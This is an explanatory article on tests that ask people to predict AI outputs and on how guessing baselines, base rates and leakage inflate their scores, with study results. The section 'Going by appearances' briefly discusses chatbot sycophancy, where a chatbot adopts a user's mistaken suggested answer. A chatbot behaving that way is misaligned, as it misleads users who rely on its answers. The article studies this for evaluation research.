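# Trivial baselines and guessing strategies in tests of predicting AI outputs

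## What a prediction test asks and why a high score can mean little

An output-prediction test measures how well a person understands an AI system by asking them to predict its outputs. The participant gets an input, such as a short film review, and names the output they expect, such as "positive" or "negative". The researcher scores the prediction against the system's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. If the system labels a scathing review "positive", only participants who predicted "positive" earn the point.

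Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, often use prediction tests. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, call prediction an important and widespread way to assess human understanding. These tests can also be used on systems other than classifiers. In one of the paper's experiments, 86 people tried to predict the square where a game-playing program would place its next piece on a 36-square board.

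The target model is the system whose outputs are being predicted, and the predictor is the person or language model making the predictions. Simulatability is the degree to which a predictor can say in advance what the target model will output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used the word in an older sense, for models so simple that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No large neural network is simulatable in Lipton's sense, but people may still predict one quite well if its behaviour is regular enough.

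### Three forms of the test

In forward simulation, the predictor sees a new input and predicts the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a classifier that labels excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. One excerpt reads, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most people would take that for a bad review, but the classifier labelled it positive. According to one explanation method, "funny" and "moment" pushed the classifier towards "positive" much harder than "sucks" pushed it towards "negative". Someone who knew that the classifier weighs these words this way could have predicted the output, while someone who only read the sentence would probably have got it wrong.

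In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input and the target model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) did this with a chatbot's yes/no answers. Participants read a starter question, the answer of a "robot" (the chatbot) and a follow-up question, then guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up. One pair of questions asks whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and then whether it could outrun a sports car. Under the heading "Very important", the instructions told participants to guess the robot's answer and not give their own opinion, even where they thought the robot was wrong or unreasonable.

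Failure prediction requires less detail, because the predictor says only whether the target model will be right or wrong, not what a wrong answer would look like. People do this informally whenever they decide whether to trust a chatbot with a question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people judging where a language model would succeed after seeing what it had got right or wrong elsewhere. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, because its strengths were not the ones they expected.

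A laboratory test of failure prediction needs to control what the participant sees. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a program that answers questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?". Participants saw the photograph and the question, but not the program's answer, and said whether the program would get it right. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and longer write-up of the work, explains that participants who saw the answer could check it against the photograph, so the test would measure how well they saw the photograph instead of how well they predicted the program. Other participants had the harder task of guessing the program's exact answer from a vocabulary of a thousand, which is a form of forward simulation.

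### Where the tests come from and what researchers use them for

The usual starting point is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). It argued that researchers had no agreed way to show that a model or an explanation was interpretable, and mostly fell back on "you'll know it when you see it". It proposed three levels of evidence. At the most realistic and most expensive level, experts do their real work with the system, as when doctors use it to diagnose patients. At the cheapest level, no people take part, and the researcher measures a formal stand-in for interpretability. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong to the middle level, where people do a simplified task. Lay participants can do it, so studies can be larger and cost less, and researchers can judge an explanation without committing to one application.

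Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a measure that depended on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the model was right. They therefore defined forward simulation as a task in which people simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Researchers still score predictions against the model's output, but participants can give the true output as their guess, and this causes most of the problems with prediction scores.

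In their version of counterfactual simulation, the person saw an input, an output and an explanation, and had to say what change to the input would produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the output on an input that had already been changed, arguing that this scales better than collecting creative answers. Later work has adopted Hase and Bansal's version, sometimes with quite large changes to the input. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) keeps the passage of text but replaces the question about it.

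One of the two uses of these tests is to check a person's mental model of a system, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define as the user's understanding of it. They treat a prediction task as one of several ways to elicit that understanding and advise against relying on any single one. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) has a typical small test of eight inputs, of which the classifier judged four forged and four authentic. Participants predicted each verdict, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and wrote down their reasons. The written reasons matter because, as *How to Answer Why* (2020) points out, a count of correct predictions does not show which mistaken belief led to the wrong ones. For instance, a user may not know that a diagnostic system uses the time of day because meals change blood sugar.

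The other use of prediction tests is to find out whether explanations help. The researcher measures how well people predict without an explanation, then with one, and attributes the difference to the explanation. Results vary widely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed some participants how confident the program was in its leading answers and showed others a map of the image regions it weighted most. Neither made a statistically significant difference to their predictions. But participants who got immediate feedback on 50 examples then predicted the program's successes and failures 13 percentage points better than those who got none.

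Explanations helped more in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022). The target model answered questions that require several facts, such as who the mother of a company's co-founder is. Participants who saw only the question and the model's answer were correct 58.17% of the time when judging whether the answer was right. Accuracy was 63.50% when participants also saw the model's answers to the simpler questions within the main question (who co-founded the company, and who his mother is).

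### What an uninformed participant can score

Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 85 right. A participant who has never seen the classifier has to predict its labels, and for each review simply reports whether the critic liked the film. If the participant reads every review correctly, their answers match the classifier's on the 85 reviews it got right and differ on the other 15. The participant scores 85% on a test of how well they understand the classifier without knowing anything about it.

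If a two-way classifier is right more often than wrong, a participant who carefully and sincerely tries to guess its output, and has nothing else to go on, does best by naming the true label. Hong and Roth's firm instruction to guess the robot's answer and not one's own would not change this.

A participant who has studied the classifier closely might foresee five of its 15 mistakes without predicting any that don't happen, and so score 90%. That knowledge probably took some effort to acquire, but it adds only five points to the score, and only the 15 reviews out of 100 that the classifier gets wrong can provide evidence of it. The problem grows as the classifier improves. If it were right 95% of the time, a stranger who judged every review correctly would score 95%, and only five reviews in 100 could distinguish the stranger from the expert.

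The figures are realistic. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier labelled 80.93% of its test reviews correctly, so a reader who always named the true label could expect to predict its output for about 81% of a random sample of them. This is one reason Hase and Bansal did not use a random sample. The shortcut depends on the subject, though. Their other classifier judged from a personal record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right 83.49% of the time. Few people could tell the true answer from such a record, so someone unfamiliar with that classifier would find it much harder to reach 83%.

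Comparing scores with and without an explanation removes some of this problem, since the stranger's 85% appears on both sides, but an explanation can also raise the score by helping people with the subject matter. Hong and Roth tested predictions of answers to questions about passages, using a language model as the predictor and giving it the target model's step-by-step reasoning. For one target model, this raised the share of exactly right predictions by 24.0 points. When the predictor used the same reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average. Much of the reasoning's benefit evidently came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. The remaining six points or so more plausibly reflect knowledge of the particular model.

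### Base rates, trivial predictors and leakage

A base rate is how often a given output, or a correct output, occurs in the set of test items. If the classifier labels 70 of the 100 reviews positive, the base rate of "positive" is 70%. If it labels 85 of them correctly, the base rate of correct outputs is 85%. A trivial predictor is a fixed rule that needs no knowledge of how the target model works, such as "always say positive" or "always give the true label". Researchers use the score of such a rule as a baseline that participants must beat before they can be credited with understanding the model. Base rates largely determine this baseline, and they vary between sets of items.

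This is why raw scores from different tests may not be comparable. In the failure-prediction test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, untrained participants scored 62.66%, while participants in Xie and colleagues' test scored 58.17% when they saw only the question and answer. But always answering "it will get this right" would have scored 58.29% in the first test, because the photograph program was right that often. The same rule would have scored 50% in the second, because Xie and colleagues had picked 50 questions that their model answered correctly and 50 that it did not. The untrained participants in the photograph study therefore beat the rule by about four points, and those in the question-answering study beat it by about eight. These margins reverse the order of the raw scores, but they do not prove that one group understood more, because the two groups saw different things and judged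 different systems.

Another fault is leakage, where the test material gives away the output, usually through the explanation. For example, LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a classification, also reports the probability that the classifier assigned to its answer. A participant who sees this for the same review whose label they must predict can copy the answer. This raises the score, and a researcher who doesn't check for leakage will conclude that the explanation taught people how the classifier works. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that both faults remain when a language model replaces the human participants.

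Designing a test therefore starts with calculating what guessing would score on the planned items. This takes only the target model's outputs and the true answers, and it can be done before any participants are involved. The result shows which items to add or drop so that guessing scores low. The next step is to check everything participants will see, especially explanations, for material that gives the output away. Only then is it worth collecting predictions and scoring them by their gain over guessing.

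## What each guessing strategy earns

In this example, a classifier labels 200 film reviews, 140 favourable and 60 unfavourable, as positive or negative. It labels 126 of the favourable reviews positive (true positives) and 14 negative (false negatives). It labels 44 of the unfavourable reviews negative (true negatives) and 16 positive (false positives). It is right on 170 reviews (85%) and outputs "positive" for 142 (71%).

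A participant who tosses a coin for each review will match the classifier's label about half the time. Several other strategies do much better.

### Naming the commonest output

The majority guess means predicting the target model's most common output every time. Here, guessing "positive" for all 200 reviews matches the classifier on 142 of them and scores 71%. The score always equals the share of items with the most common output, so if the classifier labels 95 of 100 reviews "positive", guessing "positive" every time scores 95%.

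New participants don't know which label is most common, but they can usually learn it from feedback on a few practice items. They may still not make full use of it. If 71% of the labels are positive, a participant who always answers "positive" scores 71%, but one who answers "positive" for a random 71% of the reviews scores 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%, on average. Knowing the base rate alone can therefore produce scores from 59% to 71%, depending on how the participant uses it, and the higher figure is the one to compare people with.

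If the items fall into recognisable groups, a participant can instead guess the most common output for each group. Suppose 50 of the 200 reviews are of horror films, and the classifier labels 35 of those negative and 127 of the other 150 positive. A participant who says "negative" for horror and "positive" for everything else scores 162 out of 200, or 81%, which is ten points more than the plain majority guess. In a test made up of different questions, the equivalent is to give the target model's most common output for each question. This never scores less than the majority guess, and it scores far more when the most common output differs between questions. In the film example, the participant has to know that the classifier labels most horror reviews negative, but not why, and this knowledge is useless on a set of reviews without horror films.

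### Assuming that the model is right

The assume-correct guess is to predict the true answer every time. A participant who knows all the answers would score 85%, the classifier's own accuracy. In failure prediction, the strategy doesn't require knowledge of the subject, because saying "it will get this right" 200 times also scores 85%. Kandul (2023) argues that predicting an AI system does not require being able to explain it, since one could predict its performance from its past accuracy alone.

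The assume-correct guess is hard to beat because a participant who departs from the true label gains a point if the classifier is wrong on that review and loses one if it is right. Departing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of a mistake is above one half. Suppose a participant has correctly noticed that the classifier misreads 40% of sarcastic reviews. Their best strategy in this test is still to predict the true label for every sarcastic review, so they score the same as someone who noticed nothing.

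*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging lessons about where a language model fails by how well people can then anticipate its successes and failures. It looks for groups of questions with a high error ratio, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, and treats a ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching. At exactly 0.5, the model is wrong on one question in three. A participant who responds to the lesson by predicting failure on the whole group scores 33%, while one who ignores it and predicts success throughout scores 67%. Predicting failure throughout a group beats predicting success throughout only when the ratio is above 1.

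A warning below that level can still be good advice. Stringham and colleagues observe that in medical diagnosis even an error rate of one in four may deserve a user's attention, whereas needless caution and misplaced trust lower a plain accuracy score equally. Their user study found that teaching helped people anticipate failures, on a task where earlier teaching had not made people working with the model more accurate.

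People often do worse than the assume-correct guess, even with feedback. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. Each participant saw three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after every prediction. A block contained ten baseball pictures and ten others, and the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, with three mistakes in each direction. Always naming the true label would therefore score 14. (The majority guess would score only 10, because the classifier said "baseball" for half of the pictures.)

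Participants who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 in the three blocks. They recognised baseball correctly in about 98% of the pictures, so giving their own answer each time would have got them close to 14. They evidently tried to predict the classifier's mistakes and were wrong more often than right, by about two pictures per person in the first block.

Another group also saw the four pictures closest to the one in question according to the classifier's features, and averaged 14.3 in the last block. This was a statistically significant 1.5 more than the group without those pictures, but only 0.3 more than a participant would get by assuming that the classifier was always right.

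### Giving one's own answer

Most participants don't know every true answer, so in practice they make the own-answer guess: they solve the task themselves and give the result as their prediction. Let *a* be the share of items that the person gets right and *m* the share that the model gets right. With two labels, the person's answer matches the model's output when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong label to give. If their errors are independent, so that the person is no likelier to slip on the reviews the classifier gets wrong than on any others, the expected score is

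a·m + (1 − a)(1 − m)

For a person who judges 90% of the reviews correctly, this gives 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.765 + 0.015 = 78%.

The same expression can be written as ½ + 2(a − ½)(m − ½). A person who judges reviews no better than chance (a = ½) scores 50% however accurate the model is, and a person who never errs scores *m*, the same as the assume-correct guess. If the classifier is right 85% of the time, each extra point of accuracy at judging reviews adds 0.7 points to the prediction score. Two participants who know equally little about the classifier will therefore differ by more than ten points if one judges 95% of reviews correctly and the other 80%, even though the test is meant to measure their understanding of the classifier.

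Predicting that a model will give the answer you think is correct works poorly on subjects that people find hard. Someone who judged only 60% of the personal records correctly would match the output of Hase and Bansal's income classifier on about 57% of them.

With more than two labels, two wrong answers can differ. If there are *k* possible answers and wrong ones are spread evenly, the second term shrinks to (1 − a)(1 − m)/(k − 1). For the 90% reader and the 85% model, the score falls from 78% with two options to 77% with four.

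The independence assumption matters much more. Our 90% reader misjudges 20 of the 200 reviews. If the classifier also got all 20 wrong, the score would be 95%, and if it got none of them wrong, the score would be 75%. Shared errors, where the person and the model misjudge the same reviews, are a reason to measure how people do on the task itself and not rely on the formula alone.

When a question has no correct answer, people can't use the assume-correct guess, but they still base their predictions on their own answers. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 people nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot model, made on behalf of a user. On average, they gave away 27 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but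 it gave 49. In a game where two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other, 57% of the participants cooperated. They predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so 10% of the time. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the chatbot's.

Participants' predictions also followed their own choices. For every ten extra tokens a person gave the stranger, their prediction for the chatbot was about 3.5 tokens higher. The link also appeared in a gift problem participants had never faced themselves, so they were not merely repeating their earlier answers. People with more experience of chatbots did not predict any better.

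Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average. Someone who predicted the average human choice every time would have earned no bonus, because that choice fell outside the range in all nine problems. The strategy would have worked better for predicting people. In a follow-up, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own preferences to a similar degree, but their average predictions were considerably more accurate.

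### Going by appearances

The apparent-answer guess is to predict whatever answer the wording or look of the input suggests. In a film review, that is often the label that goes with the most emotive word. Suppose a favourable review of a horror film reads, "Brutal, terrifying, and I couldn't look away." A participant who goes by "brutal" and "terrifying" predicts "negative". If the classifier also gives those words a lot of weight, its output is "negative" too, and the participant scores even though the classifier is wrong. The assume-correct guess fails on this item, as does the own-answer guess of anyone who understood the review.

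Guessing the apparent answer scores c·m + w·(1 − m) on average, where *m* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the share of its right answers that match the apparent answer, and *w* is the share of its wrong answers that do. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate, and the emotive words suggest its answer in 90% of the reviews it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The strategy then scores 0.765 + 0.09, or 85.5%, slightly better than the 85% from knowing every true label, and the participant need not have understood the reviews. The strategy does worse if the classifier relies on other words, as Hase and Bansal's apparently did when it gave "funny" more weight than "sucks".

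With chatbots, the apparent answer is often one the user has suggested. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's B, but is the answer A or B?" when the answer is A. The apparent-answer guess is B and the assume-correct guess is A. If the chatbot goes along with such mistaken suggestions 60% of the time, the apparent-answer guess scores 60% on these questions and the assume-correct guess scores 40%. If it goes along 20% of the time, the scores are 20% and 80%. When the user's suggestion is correct, the two guesses are the same, so the strategies score similarly on a set where most suggestions are correct.

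The better guess therefore depends on how sycophantic the chatbot is, meaning how inclined it is to tell users what they want to hear. People may underestimate this. Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) predicted a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, and significantly underestimated its sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because the study compared the predictions with measurements of the model's internal activity, not with how often it gave way to users.

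### The pattern behind the total

A total score can't distinguish these strategies, but separate scores for the four groups of reviews often can. The table shows the percentage of items in each group on which each strategy is expected to match the classifier. The last row is for an invented participant who has some insight into the classifier's mistakes but makes some bad predictions elsewhere.

| Strategy | 126 true positives | 14 false negatives | 16 false positives | 44 true negatives | All 200 |
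|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess ("positive") | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| Assume-correct guess, every true label known | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Own-answer guess, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 78% |
| Apparent-answer guess, as above | 90% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Participant with some insight | 80% | 71% | 69% | 77% | 78% |

The own-answer guesser and the participant with some insight have the same total, but on the 30 reviews that the classifier gets wrong, the guesser can expect to match its label 3 times, while the participant matches it 21 times. A majority guesser matches every review the classifier labels "positive" and none it labels "negative", whether or not the label is right.

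Someone who gives their own answer, at 90% accuracy, will match seven or more of the classifier's 30 mistakes less than 3% of the time, so a participant who matches 21 is almost certainly doing something else. But a participant who sees only 20 of the reviews will see about three mistakes, too few to tell what that person is doing. The researcher then has to pool participants or include more of the classifier's mistakes.

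The apparent-answer guess is harder to detect because it does well on the classifier's mistakes, which looks like insight. To detect it, the researcher needs reviews where the emotive words suggest one sentiment and the classifier predicts the other.

It also helps to ask people whether they are guessing. Hong and Roth required a yes or no for every question, but told participants who had no idea what the chatbot would answer to choose "not confident" and explain why they could not guess. Forced answers add lucky guesses to the total, but a researcher can use these notes to find many of them afterwards.

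### Learned base rates in a photograph-question test

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study of a program that answers questions about photographs shows how people's scores compare with these rules before and after practice. The researchers recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw 100 photographs with the same one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" or "What room is this?". The first 50 photographs were for practice and the last 50 were the test. Only some workers got feedback after each practice item. Nobody could take part twice, because what they had learned about the program would have carried over.

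In failure prediction, feedback raised the workers' score from 62.66% to 75.75%, against 58.29% for always answering "correct".

For the exact-answer test, the researchers paired questions with random photographs, so most pairs made no sense. A worker might have to predict the program's answer to "What color is the umbrella?" for a picture without an umbrella. When a question doesn't fit the picture, workers gain little from working out the right answer or giving their own, so guessing the program's common answers matters more. Always guessing its most common answer overall, "no", would have scored 13.4%, and guessing its most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43%. Workers scored 21.27% without feedback and 51.11% with it.

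Part of that gain of nearly 30 points must come from learning the program's most common answer to each question. Anyone could score 31.43% by always giving those answers, which is about ten points above 21.27% and accounts for a third of the gain. The effect varies widely by question. "Is it raining?" was the only yes/no question of the seven, so for "no" to make up 13.4% of all the answers, the program must have said "no" to about 94% of the photographs in that group. A worker with this question could have scored about the same without looking at the pictures. For the other six questions, the most common answers would have scored only about 21% on average.

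Only part of the other two thirds of the gain reflects insight into the program. Workers predicting its answer to "What time is it?" learned from feedback that it gave answers like "daytime" rather than clock times. They could then look at the photograph and answer the question themselves in the program's vocabulary. Knowing what kind of answer to expect is a sort of base rate, though guessing the same answer every time would not capture it. Other workers learned something closer to how the program worked, noticing that it could not count people accurately and that its numbers followed the general layout of the scene. A baseline of people's own answers, restricted to those the program usually gives, would help separate these two kinds of learning.

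The failure-prediction gain is open to the same doubt. The 58.29% comes from one rule for all seven questions, but each worker had only one question and could learn from 50 examples whether the program usually got it right. Suppose the program was right 80% of the time on four of the questions and 30% of the time on the other three. Its overall accuracy would be 58.6%, almost the real figure. Workers who learned only to always answer "correct" on the first four questions and "wrong" on the other three would average 75.7%, which is what the trained workers scored. The real accuracies may have been more even, in which case the workers learned more than this. Comparing their scores with the best constant answer for each question would show whether they did.

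The size of these effects is also somewhat uncertain. The 2017 write-up by Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives the same scores as the later paper, both with and without feedback, and attributes them to 28 people across both tasks, or about seven per score. Most of the later paper's 280 workers were evidently testing other conditions, such as the explanations.

The earlier write-up also describes a broader test without any practice, in which 88 people predicted whether the program would succeed or fail on 1,000 question-and-photograph pairs, drawn from about 1,400 common questions. They were right 59.88% of the time, while always predicting success would have scored 61.52%. They predicted success 75.46% of the time. Guessing at random at that rate would have scored about 56%, so they had some sense of which questions the program would fail, but they predicted failure too often to beat always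 predicting success.

Whether learned base rates should count as understanding depends on what the test is for. A user who knows that the program nearly always says "no" to questions about rain can avoid being misled by it, but may not know how it handles photographs. Accurate prediction and a correct mental model tend to go together. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose idea of an algorithm's objective fully matched the real one predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and average accuracy fell as the match got worse. But many participants with a partial match, or none, also predicted very well.

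### Predicting whether a chatbot will be right

When a chatbot is usually right, always guessing that it is correct is a hard baseline to beat. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 911 people school mathematics problems from an international test. Each person solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had answered each one correctly. ChatGPT was right on 82% of the problems, and the average estimate was 80%. Of all the estimates, 43% were 100%, but only 3% of the participants gave 100% every time.

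The averages agree closely, but participants were poor at telling which problems ChatGPT would get wrong. Their estimates fell from around 90% on the problems people find easiest to around 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. A participant who said 82% every time would have done better than one who adjusted the estimate for difficulty.

These adjustments are a form of the own-answer guess, since people expect the chatbot to struggle where they do. People solved 67% of the problems on average. If someone predicted success on exactly the problems they could solve, the formula gives an average score of 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 0.18, or about 61%. Always predicting success would have scored 82%. The participants were less extreme, and their average estimate was above one half even on the hardest problems. If they had to choose between "right"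 and "wrong", most would probably have said "right" nearly every time and scored close to 82%.

Seeing a few of the chatbot's answers does not necessarily correct this. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's study lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after learning that it had failed an easy problem than after learning that it had failed a hard one, even though the difference meant little for ChatGPT. Vafa and colleagues found that for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a language model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other.

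A similar comparison is possible when people judge a chatbot's answers instead of predicting them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot before deciding, and they knew it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants scored 55% before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. The 16-point improvement therefore doesn't show that they were good at judging when to trust the chatbot.

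## Choosing items so that guessing fails

Recchia and colleagues set their chatbot's accuracy by choosing the questions, and any researcher who can run the target model in advance can do the same. In a balanced item set, each output is equally common and the model is right on exactly half of the items, so the simplest guessing strategies do no better than a coin toss.

### Building a balanced set

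The researcher collects a pool of items with known true answers, runs the target model on all of them and sorts them into true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. They then draw the same number at random from each group. The smallest group limits the size of the set. The classifier in the 200-review example produced only 14 false negatives, so the largest balanced set has 56 reviews.

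The classifier labels 28 of those 56 reviews "positive", so the majority guess scores 50%. The classifier is right on 28 of the 56, so the assume-correct guess also scores 50%. Someone who judges 90% of reviews correctly, and whose errors are independent of the classifier's, matches 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, which averages 50%. In the formula from the last section, ½ + 2(a − ½)(m − ½), setting *m* to ½ removes the second term, so the person's accuracy no longer affects the score. The own-answer guesser and the participant with some insight tied at 78% on the 200 reviews. On the balanced set, the guesser would score 50% and the participant about 74%.

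Balancing only one of the two properties still lets guessing score above 50%. If a researcher took all 30 of the classifier's errors and 30 random reviews that it got right, about 38 of the 60 outputs would be "positive", and always guessing "positive" would score 63%. The baseball pictures of Glasgow and colleagues had balanced outputs but too few errors.

The balance should also hold within any group of items that participants can recognise, such as the horror reviews. Otherwise, participants can still beat 50% by guessing the most common output for each group. The researcher can draw equally from the four cells within each genre, or at least calculate the score a participant would get by always giving the best constant answer for each genre.

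Everyone should see the same items, with and without explanations. Small sets of items differ in difficulty, so if the group with explanations happens to get an easier set, the explanations will seem to have helped. Using the same items means the study covers fewer different items. Hase and Bansal, who matched items this way, note that it made their estimates less precise for the same number of responses.

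Participants should also have to answer every item. Anchor, for example, is an explanation method that finds a short rule, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet", under which the classifier nearly always gives the same output. If participants can skip items, they can answer only where a rule applies and score very well on a small part of the test. Requiring an answer to every item also tests them on the items that the rules don't cover.

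Finally, participants need to know that half of the items are errors. Otherwise they will sensibly assume that the classifier is usually right, and will score 50% regardless of what they have learned about it. Feedback on practice items teaches participants whatever error rate those items have, so the practice set needs the same balance as the test.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) used equal numbers of true and false answers for two of its three question types, so that participants could not learn to favour one answer. Researchers can also check understanding with a short screening test, but this changes who remains in the sample. The same study excluded people who failed the practice questions, which removed many who were rushing through for the payment. This may have raised accuracy, because the remaining participants could already do the task reasonably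 well.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Later tests of this kind followed the design of Hase and Bansal's study. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and tested them in person. They excluded two students who scored low on a screening test that covered the data balancing, and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten students took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

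Hase and Bansal's film-review and income classifiers were about 81% and 83% accurate, so a person could have predicted most of their outputs just by giving the correct label. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal drew equally from the four combinations of correct label and classifier output. For the counterfactual test, they chose the altered inputs so that the output stayed the same half of the time.

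In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new items again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the classifier's output on altered inputs twice, and saw explanations of the original outputs only in the second round.

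The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary, and a composite of the other four. A prototype explanation shows the known example that the classifier treats as most similar to the input, and a decision-boundary explanation shows a series of edits that would flip the output. The table gives the students' accuracy before they saw explanations and the change afterwards, in percentage points. The ± figures give 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. The first two columns pool both kinds of simulation, and the last two pool both datasets.

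| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% ± 7.07 | 70.74% ± 6.96 | 69.71% ± 6.16 | 63.13% ± 7.87 |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
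| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold, for LIME on income records and for prototypes in counterfactual simulation, are statistically significant. Their intervals run from about 2 to 20 points and from about 1 to 18, so either effect could be large or almost nothing. The other 18 intervals all include zero, but most also include gains of ten points or more, so Hase and Bansal advise caution and say the other methods may help even though the study did not show it. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

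Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object to two features of the design. Students saw the true labels while learning, which Colin and colleagues think serves no purpose and can bias people. Students also always took the test first without explanations and then with them. By the second round they had gone through the 16 examples twice, so some of the gain may come from rereading. Colin and colleagues assigned different participants to each condition, which removes the order effect but needs more people.

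The scores before explanations matter as much as the gains. On a balanced set, guessing should score 50%, yet students who had seen 16 examples averaged 71% on the income records. They may have learned a good deal from those examples, but they may also have shared the classifier's assumptions about who earns more than $50,000, such as that married people with degrees do. In that case, their own answers would match its output even where both were wrong. Hase and Bansal did not ask the students what they themselves thought each person earned, so the scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

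### Errors that people and models share

Balancing a test between items the model got right and items it got wrong brings the accuracy of guessing that the model gives one's own answer down to 50% only if the person's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about a classifier is 95% accurate on the reviews it gets right but only 55% accurate on those it gets wrong, because the same reviews are hard for both. On a balanced set with two labels, the reader's own answers match the classifier's output on 95% of the reviews it gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, or 70% overall.

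On a balanced set, the own-answer guess scores ½ + ½(a₁ − a₀), where a₁ is the person's accuracy on items the model gets right and a₀ is their accuracy on items it gets wrong.

People can be much less accurate on questions that a model gets wrong than on those it gets right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions from people and from Anthropic's Sonnet model. The questions came from tasks relevant to overseeing AI, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model was right on 65.3%. But people were right on only 36.7% of the questions that the model got wrong, so they must have been right on about 76% of those it got right. If every question had two possible answers, people who gave their own answers as predictions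 of the model's would score about 70% on a balanced selection, the same as the invented reader. Some of the questions had more than two, so the real figure would probably be lower.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The model was wrong on about 31% of items, but the items it got wrong and people got right made up only 8.9% of the total.

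People and language models can make the same errors for reasons other than shared knowledge. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both filled a gap in short scenes. Both could work out when soup gets warmer, but tended to go wrong when the soup was on a table, where the answer is "colder". Changing a single word could make an item easy or hard for both.

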